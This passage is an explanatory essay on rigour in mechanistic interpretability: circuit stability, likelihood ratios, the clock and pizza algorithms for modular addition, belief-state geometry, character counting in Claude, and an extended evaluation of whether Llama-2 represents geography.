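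For a claim about one network, resampling the texts is a good first step because the analyst can reuse saved activations, but it isn't enough. In Mahale's experiment, fixing the seed reduced disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, so error bars based on seeds alone would have reflected almost none of it. The analyst should next change the score and the method of removing activations, comparing circuits of similar size. A second person can then repeat the work from the data and the question, without seeing the first circuit.

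Researchers should also test each circuit with only its own connections. They often keep every connection that leaves a selected component, even those outside the circuit. In the largest copying model, keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the circuit common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, which made a very incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples and an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. That is reasonable for fast methods, but the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU hours, roughly 10 hours each, so 100 repeats for one circuit would take nearly 1,000 hours.

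A few repeats already help a lot. Suppose a method selects each important connection 90 per cent of the time and each irrelevant one 10 per cent of the time, independently in each run. If the analyst keeps connections that appear in most runs, the results are:

| Runs | Important connections kept | Irrelevant ones kept, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 |
| 3 | 97% | 28 |
| 5 | 99% | 9 |

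Three runs remove most of the noise found in a single run, and five remove most of what is left. If the method selects a connection half the time, more runs would do little to settle whether it belongs, since it may be one of two equally good options.

Requiring a connection to appear every time is too strict. In the largest copying model, connections common to all five conditions kept only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, while those in at least three of the five kept nearly all of it. If different runs include different backup paths, the strict rule deletes all of them.

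Researchers should therefore report the share of runs that selected each connection, and any rival circuits that did equally well. They might write, "Sixty connections appeared in at least three of five runs, and together they keep 97 per cent of the accuracy. Two different circuits complete the task equally well, and we found no intervention that distinguishes them." For the two-path network under the usual test, they would write "either path is enough" instead of naming one path.

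Mahale proposes listing all defensible settings and reporting what share of them supports the most common claim. This is worth doing, but the share depends on which settings are listed. Ten slight variations of a poor method would count as ten settings, so a high share doesn't mean the claim is probably true.

### Does the network run one algorithm anyway?

A realist would say that these disagreements reflect the analysts rather than the network, which runs one particular calculation. If ten people describe that calculation in ten incompatible ways, at least nine of them are wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject this view, but points out that a realist who wants to know the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the other nine descriptions, which means the explanation has to be identifiable.

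The realist can get that evidence for the two-path network, because setting one part at a time proves that it has two paths. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to run such experiments, since they can read every weight and change any activation.

The XOR networks are a harder case. Méloux and colleagues had every weight and still found thousands of explanations, so more measurement would not have helped. The invented neuron's activation has three levels, and each gate ignores a difference between two of them, so there is no hidden fact about whether the neuron computes OR or AND. The realist needs a stricter definition of what it means for a network to run an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues discuss one option, which is to require that an explanation cover all the network's states, with a reason given for anything left out. For this neuron, that would favour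 "adds up its inputs" over both gates. Nobody has yet shown that such a definition leaves only one explanation in a large model.

Others argue that an explanation only has to predict or control the network, so having several may be harmless. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. However, rival circuits don't always lead to the same predictions about what happens when the network is changed. "A only" correctly predicts every ordinary output of the two-path network, but removing A to switch the behaviour off would change nothing.

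## Ask for predictions that only a real pattern would get right

Rival explanations of a network often fit existing measurements equally well. To choose between them, the analyst has to find a case where their predictions differ, write those predictions down, and then check which is right. A good fit to existing data is weaker evidence, because the analyst may have adjusted the explanation until it fitted. Data that played no part in finding the explanation don't have this problem, as with the fifth hydrogen line that Balmer's formula predicted.

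### How much a successful prediction is worth

The weight of a success is a ratio:

P(success, if the pattern is real) / P(success, if it isn't)

Statisticians call this the *likelihood ratio*. It is the Bayes factor for a single result, so multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds.

Suppose an analyst thinks a direction tracks anger, while a colleague thinks it only tracks rude words. The anger explanation starts with a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25 to 1. A safe test compares angry emails with friendly ones. Both explanations predict that the angry emails will score higher, because they contain more rude words. A riskier test compares a coldly polite letter of complaint with a cheerful message full of swearing. The letter should score higher if the direction tracks anger, but almost certainly not if it only tracks rude words.

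| Prediction | If it tracks anger | If it doesn't | Ratio | Odds after success | Odds after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.28 (22%) | 0.125 (11%) |
| Risky | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 22.5 (96%) | 0.025 (2.5%) |

The ratio depends mostly on the 0.01, which is easy to get wrong. The direction might instead track complaints of any kind, which would also make the letter score higher. If that explanation gives the result a probability of 0.5, the ratio against it is only 1.8.

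### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero after a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They proposed that it works as follows:

1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, which gives it the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers go round the circle.
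2. Add the angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer.

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

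This explanation implies that the output weights should read only ten directions from the MLP, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Those ten directions reproduced the weights with an error below 0.55 per cent of their size. This was partly a fit, since the analysts had read the five frequencies off the same network. Removing parts of the calculation was a harder test:

| What they removed | Loss (lower is better) |
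|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| Everything in the outputs outside the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Everything in the MLP activations outside the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| The ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing nearly everything except those directions improved its performance, whereas a mistaken simplification would probably have removed something useful.

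The explanation also helped show how the network learned. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums and soon got them right, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. If the network had found the method suddenly, removing the five frequencies should have started to do harm at the jump. Instead, removing them did more and more harm from about pass 1,400, while the ordinary loss stayed flat. The jump came later, as the network lost its memorized answers.

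Nanda and colleagues could calculate this only because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would happen.

### A rival with the same circles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on 59 numbers. One had standard attention, and the other had fixed attention, which removed its easiest way to do the multiplication that step 2 needs. Both still placed the numbers on circles.

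Zhong and colleagues proposed that the second network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, which is half of the answer, 6. They called this the pizza algorithm, because it uses the inside of the circle, and the original one the clock. The pizza's score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart. On a 12-hour clock, it is 1 for equal numbers, 0.71 for numbers three hours apart and 0 for numbers opposite each other. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, even though the answers are 8 and 10. A pizza network therefore needs several circles that fail on different pairs.

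A circle is about equally likely under the clock and pizza algorithms, so finding one can't show which a network uses. Removing frequencies doesn't distinguish them well either, since both depend on a few. But only the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two input numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent each network's score was of that distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.85 for the network with standard attention and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention. When they kept a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula 75 per cent.

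They also found that only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, so an analyst who studied one network could easily have overestimated how common either algorithm is.

Whether networks use the clock at all is now disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded both original trained networks and studied all neurons of the same frequency as a group. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the clock, as first described, does not occur in practice. Their work builds on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which treats the two as versions of a more general method.

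The shared disc is good evidence against the original version of step 2. But a shared shape at one stage doesn't prove that the whole calculation is the same, and anyone proposing a single algorithm would still have to explain the gap between 0.85 and 0.17. The evidence for the few frequencies and their role in the output is stronger. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

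Research on large language models also shows why we shouldn't infer an algorithm from a circle. Llama 3.1 8B has an orderly curve for the months. But *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found the model answers "What month is four months after June?" by ordinary addition, using patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, rather than by moving around a circle of twelve.

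### A fractal calculated in advance

In the next case, theory fixed the shape before anyone looked for it. A *hidden Markov model* is a simple process that moves between hidden states and writes a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything so far. After a symbol x, the new belief in state j is

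Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(write x and move to j, from i) / P(x)

For example, one process writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. At first the observer gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. After seeing a 1, the observer knows that this digit was either the fixed 1 or the random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the next digit is random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the next digit is certainly 0.

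A process called Mess3 has three hidden states and emits three symbols. An observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each symbol the observer sees maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy, so there are nine copies after two symbols and 27 after three. The possible belief states form a fractal, which anyone can calculate from the process alone.

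Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 without showing it the hidden states. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that best satisfied

belief state ≈ W × activation + c

This turned 64 activation numbers into three probabilities, and the fractal appeared.

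Regression can sometimes produce such a picture from noise, so the controls matter. The fractal also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and plotted the other 80 per cent. It emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different activations, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, because the average is the best guess when the activations carry no information about the belief states assigned to them.

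But the network might represent only the probabilities of the next symbol, which it needs for its task. None of these controls rules that out. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that for Mess3, these probabilities and the belief states are linear transformations of each other. The fractal therefore can't show whether the network represents belief states or only next-symbol probabilities.

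Another process can distinguish a network that tracks belief states from one that tracks only next-digit probabilities. It generates two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next digit, so a network that kept only those probabilities would merge them. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) much better than they matched distances between next-digit probabilities (R² = 0.31). The regression was fitted to predict belief states, which favours the first figure, but it could not have separated states with identical activations.

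However, the pattern was missing from the last layer and from every other single layer. It appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers. The theory allows this, since the last layer can drop distinctions that don't help predict the next digit. But this prediction was less risky than the Mess3 one, because the researchers could look for the pattern in several places.

Unlike Shai and colleagues, Balcells and colleagues tested whether models use their belief states, in six language models that had not been trained on such processes. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from each of 40 processes. A regression on the activations recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 on held-out symbols. Replacing the relevant part of the activations with the correct belief state kept the models' predictions about as good as before, but replacing it with an unrelated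 belief state made them much worse.

These models may still only approximate the theory. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a program that looks at just the last three to five symbols. Some results were weak or absent in the smallest model, and the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well.

Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary language, so nobody can calculate the shape in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes, but warns that latents can also form these shapes by dividing up a single variable. It found support from both prediction and intervention for only one group of latents. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) added a known hidden variable to realistic text, but its evidence linking the theory to the shapes of concepts is only correlational.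 *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which candidate states must also predict new transitions and have the expected effect when an analyst changes them.

### Counting characters to break a line

Text in emails and source code often has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a language model has to keep track of how many characters the line contains, although the model receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

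They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found a twisting curve, partly like a helix, in six dimensions. The ripples in the curve are weak evidence, since Gurnee and colleagues show that they arise whenever many ordered points have to fit into a few dimensions. Other parts of the explanation had stronger tests:

| Claim | Test | Intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Six dimensions carry the character count | Remove them, or insert the average for another count | Yes |
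| Two dimensions carry the number of characters left | The same | Yes |
| Counting heads attend to the previous line break | Insert characters that draw their attention away | Yes, in the text |
| Other heads rotate the count to compare it with the line width | Compare the curves after applying the heads' weights | No |
| Several heads build up the count together | Add up their outputs | No |
| A flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't | Use it to classify real text | No |

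Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and a limit of about 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop. Inserting the activations for other character counts changed whether the model broke the line. These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the count, but they don't test whether the curve's exact shape matters.

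The riskiest prediction came from studying the attention heads on other text. In listings of changes to computer code, the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the string "@@". Gurnee and colleagues then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it had nothing to do with code. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break.

Any odd string might have the same effect, so the researchers tested 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, but "a few" disrupted it substantially. Suppose "a few" means nine. If "@@" were just another odd string, the probability that it would disrupt the line break substantially would be 9/180, or 0.05. If that probability is 0.9 under the proposed explanation, the likelihood ratio would be 18.

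Todd and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing its three dimensions made the line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained a copy of the model to make its helix more regular, which reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But the training had evidently changed something else that mattered, because patching only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The same thing happened with months. Training the number patterns raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, but patching them into the original model raised it only to 37.3.

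### Judging an interpretation by whether it can fail

A benchmark is useful because a model can score badly on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretations could help evaluate models too, but only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For a claim about the cause of a fault, the paper requires a stable part of the network, predictable effects from changing that part, and clear criteria for success and failure.

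In one of their examples, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form, and a neuron seems to drive this choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "male" both fit the neuron perfectly. But only "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the two labels.

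Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three criteria. They give SAEs a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and a fail for reproducibility, while attention maps fail all three. These grades are judgements about methods, but falsifiability is a property of claims. An analyst could use the same linear probe to support a vague claim about "understanding" or to test for a fractal calculated in advance.

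### What a failed prediction should cost

Suppose the anger direction has passed the test with the polite letter, so its odds are 22.5 to 1. It then scores low on sarcastic complaints. The analyst can keep the explanation by adding "except in sarcasm", but the exception lowers the odds.

Before the test, the analyst might have given a 70 per cent chance to there being no exceptions and 3 per cent to each of ten possible ones, including sarcasm. If each version is certain of its own predictions, the anger explanation as a whole gave this result a probability of only 0.03. The rude-word explanation might have given it 0.9, since sarcastic complaints are often polite. The odds fall to

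22.5 × 0.03/0.9 = 0.75

which is a probability of 43 per cent. Someone who had proposed the exception before the test would not have avoided the cost, because that version started with only 3 per cent of the explanation's probability.

The explanation can regain support if the exception leads to a new prediction. Here, the scores should rise when someone rewrites the same complaints sincerely, still without rude words. If a rise has a probability of 0.9 under the revised explanation and 0.1 under the rival, observing one brings the odds back up to 6.75 to 1, or 87 per cent. An exception that leads to no new test, like leaving Neptune out of Bode's law, gives the explanation no way to regain support.

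A failed test counts only against claims that predicted a different result. The cleaner helix barely helped Llama, which is evidence against the idea that an irregular helix causes most of its errors. The removal test still supports the idea that Llama uses the helix.

Sometimes the test is faulty. The analyst should try it on a network with a planted answer before seeing the result on the real network. An analyst who checks the test only after a failure will find excuses for failures and leave lucky successes unexamined.

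## One claim judged from start to finish: maps of the world in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave language models the names of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. When plotted, the predictions form a recognisable map of the world. Other researchers have since tested most parts of the claim that language models represent space, so it is a good example for applying the checks in order.

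### The data and the claim

The main dataset contains 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each place's name through a model and saved the activation on the name's last token. They then fitted the probe to some of the places and tested it on the others. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and trained similar probes to predict dates, such as when historical figures died.

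They scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average)

Suppose three towns lie at latitudes 0, 30 and 60, and the probe predicts 10, 30 and 50. If you always guess the average, 30, the squared errors add up to 1,800. The probe's add up to 200, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or about 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below zero.

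| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the largest model's score for the world to only 0.926, so the linear probe missed little.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn linear representations of space and time, that the same representations cover different kinds of place, and that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They also argued, from experiments on single neurons, that the models use these representations. They only conjectured that a fuller model of the world builds on these representations.

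### Could luck explain it?

The nine models they studied have 292 layers in total, so six datasets give 1,752 probes, not counting variations in the prompt. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/1,752, or about 0.00003. With roughly 7,900 test places, even a correlation of 0.05 between predicted and true latitude (an R² of about 0.002) would pass.

But places in the same country are not independent. If each of the roughly 270 countries and territories in the test data counted as one case, the correlation would have to reach about 0.25, for an R² of about 0.06. The actual scores are so far above both figures that the size of the search doesn't matter. The choice of layer also matters little, because scores rise smoothly through the first half of each model and then level off.

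The analysts' expectations had little chance to affect the scores, because the true coordinates came from a database and a program measured the errors. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis of Llama-2-7B and got an R² of 0.87, close to the original 0.88.

### How much the word embeddings explain

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment that narrows the claim. The experimenters compared Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, with 100 copies that kept its trained embeddings but had random layers. They averaged the activations over each name's tokens.

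The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. In the copies, the random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the copies, with a Z of about 25:

Z = (trained model's R² − average R² of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies' R²

A Z of 25 rules out luck but doesn't measure the size of the improvement. If the copies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.003, for example, the trained model would be ahead by only 0.075. Its R² would be about 0.455, barely above that of the embeddings. Random layers make the coordinates harder to read, so the embeddings are the stronger baseline here.

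The embeddings probably do so well partly because place names contain clues. About a quarter of the names in the dataset include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe that has learned where Iowa is can place every county in it.

In Llama-2-7B, the layers add much more. Barenholtz averaged the model's input embeddings over each name and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, while a middle-to-late layer reached 0.88 for both. Llama's trained layers therefore do add information about location, but they account only for the improvement over the embeddings' scores.

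To explain where the map comes from, Karkada and colleagues showed that the statistics of which words occur together are enough to predict that a linear probe can read coordinates.

### Coordinates or countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark explain how a probe could also draw a good map from activations that record only which country each place is in. If the model has a separate direction for each country, the probe can multiply each direction by that country's average latitude and add up the results. The geography would then be in the probe's weights rather than in the model.

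Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. A high R² is therefore no evidence that a model represents where places are within their countries.

Barenholtz also compared the models with simple word embeddings, or static word vectors, and with similar vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish places with the same name. For 5,984 test places, the results for latitude and longitude were:

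| Source of the prediction | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors and Pythia-2.8B have almost the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can obscure a big difference in typical accuracy.

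The correlations within countries are low, but they probably understate what Llama-2-7B contains, because a worldwide probe gains far more from getting the country right than from locating places within it. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country. A new probe could then hardly predict absolute coordinates, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict, these correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain more than a list of countries, though the extra information could be a finer list of states and provinces rather than continuous coordinates.

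### Places missing from the probe's training data

If a model has a true coordinate system, a probe trained on every country but one should also work for that country. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and measured the *proximity error*, the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to a given place's true location than that place's own prediction is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error was 0.071 when the probe's training data included the country and 0.164 when it didn't.

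The probe tended to get the missing country's relative position right but not its absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for learned coordinates, because labels for larger regions could have the same effect. For example, a direction for "Scandinavian" would put Norway near Sweden.

Barenholtz left out whole continents, and the probes failed. For Llama-2-7B, R² over all the left-out places was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. The test is harsh for the Americas, because few other places are as far west and the probe has to extrapolate a long way. But other continents cover nearly all of Europe's latitudes, and the median latitude error for Europe was still 34 degrees, or about 3,800 km, which is roughly how much farther north London is than Timbuktu. Larger models might do better, but Barenholtz did not test any.

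### What happens when researchers change the map

Gurnee and Tegmark set single neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero to test whether the model uses location. When they zeroed one "space neuron", the worst-affected predictions were mainly about climate, and in the worst case the probability of the right token fell to about an eighth. Zeroing another made the model worse at completing phrases like "one of the oldest cities in" with "Europe". These neurons evidently matter in some passages, but the paper lists only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron and includes no random neurons for comparison. Neurons that respond to tropical climates and to Europe could produce the same lists without storing any coordinates.

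Their evidence for time is better. Fixing one neuron's activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They compared this neuron with nine random neurons from the same layer.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) used a coordinate probe to adjust GPT-Neo's activations for a city, then had the model name the city's country. Moving the activations towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it almost to zero.

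The two changes may have differed greatly in size. Chen and colleagues took 80 steps in each direction. With a linear probe and squared errors, each step can multiply the error by a constant. If each step towards the target cuts the error by 5 per cent, 80 steps leave less than 2 per cent of it, and the prediction moves no further than the original error. If each step away adds 5 per cent, the error ends up about 50 times as large. A change that large could cause the collapse whether or not the model uses coordinates.

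In a more informative test, they shifted GPT-Neo's representation of Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. They had trained a separate classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. After the shift, its scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, as a spatial explanation predicts. The changes were too small to alter the classifier's answer.

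*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that Chen and colleagues tested only the correspondence with the real map. A probe trained on a map with the countries shuffled might steer the model just as well, in which case the effect would come from the differences between countries rather than their positions.

More recent experiments have not settled the question:

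- *RAVEL* (2024) is an editing test for facts about cities, like the one that moved Paris to Japan. When *MIB* (2025) tried five methods on it, all of them did worse on country than on continent or language.
- Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found that the cities in three newer models fitted a sphere better than a flat map. However, their interventions covered dates and times, not cities.
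- De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, patched activations for "near" into prompts that gave a distance from a city, using 249 British places. The effect was strong where the prompt stated the number of miles, so it may have more to do with numbers than with a stored map.

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found that patching along single directions changed models' numeric answers, such as birth years, though sometimes with large side effects. This suggests a better experiment for places. An analyst could shift the model's representation of a city north, within the city's own country, and check whether answers about its climate and neighbouring towns change to match while answers about its country and language stay the same. Random directions and a shuffled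 map would serve as controls.

### The verdict

| Check | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,752 probes, but R² up to 0.91 when about 0.06 would be enough | Passes |
| Analysts' expectations | Coordinates from a database, errors measured by a program | Passes |
| Other models and analysts | Scores rise with model size, and an independent repeat got 0.87 | Passes |
| Random layers | In Pythia-160M, 0.45 from embeddings, 0.38 after random layers, Z about 25 for the trained model | Passes, with a smaller effect |
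| Origin | Word statistics predict such maps | Text is enough to explain the map |
| Coordinates or countries | The country alone gives 0.96 to 0.97, but some order remains within countries | Mostly countries |
| Left-out regions | Proximity error rises from 0.071 to 0.164 for countries, and R² is negative for continents | Partial success for countries, failure for continents |
| Use | Some neurons matter, and moving Tokyo shifts the scores the right way but too little | Suggestive, not established |

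At most, this evidence supports the following claim: "Llama-2 models have learned to turn the name of a place into activations from which a linear probe can read its approximate location, much more accurately than from the models' word embeddings. Most of that accuracy comes from identifying the right country, but the activations also contain some information about where in the country the place is. Some neurons related to location affect the models' predictions, but it is still unknown whether the models use anything like latitude and longitude."
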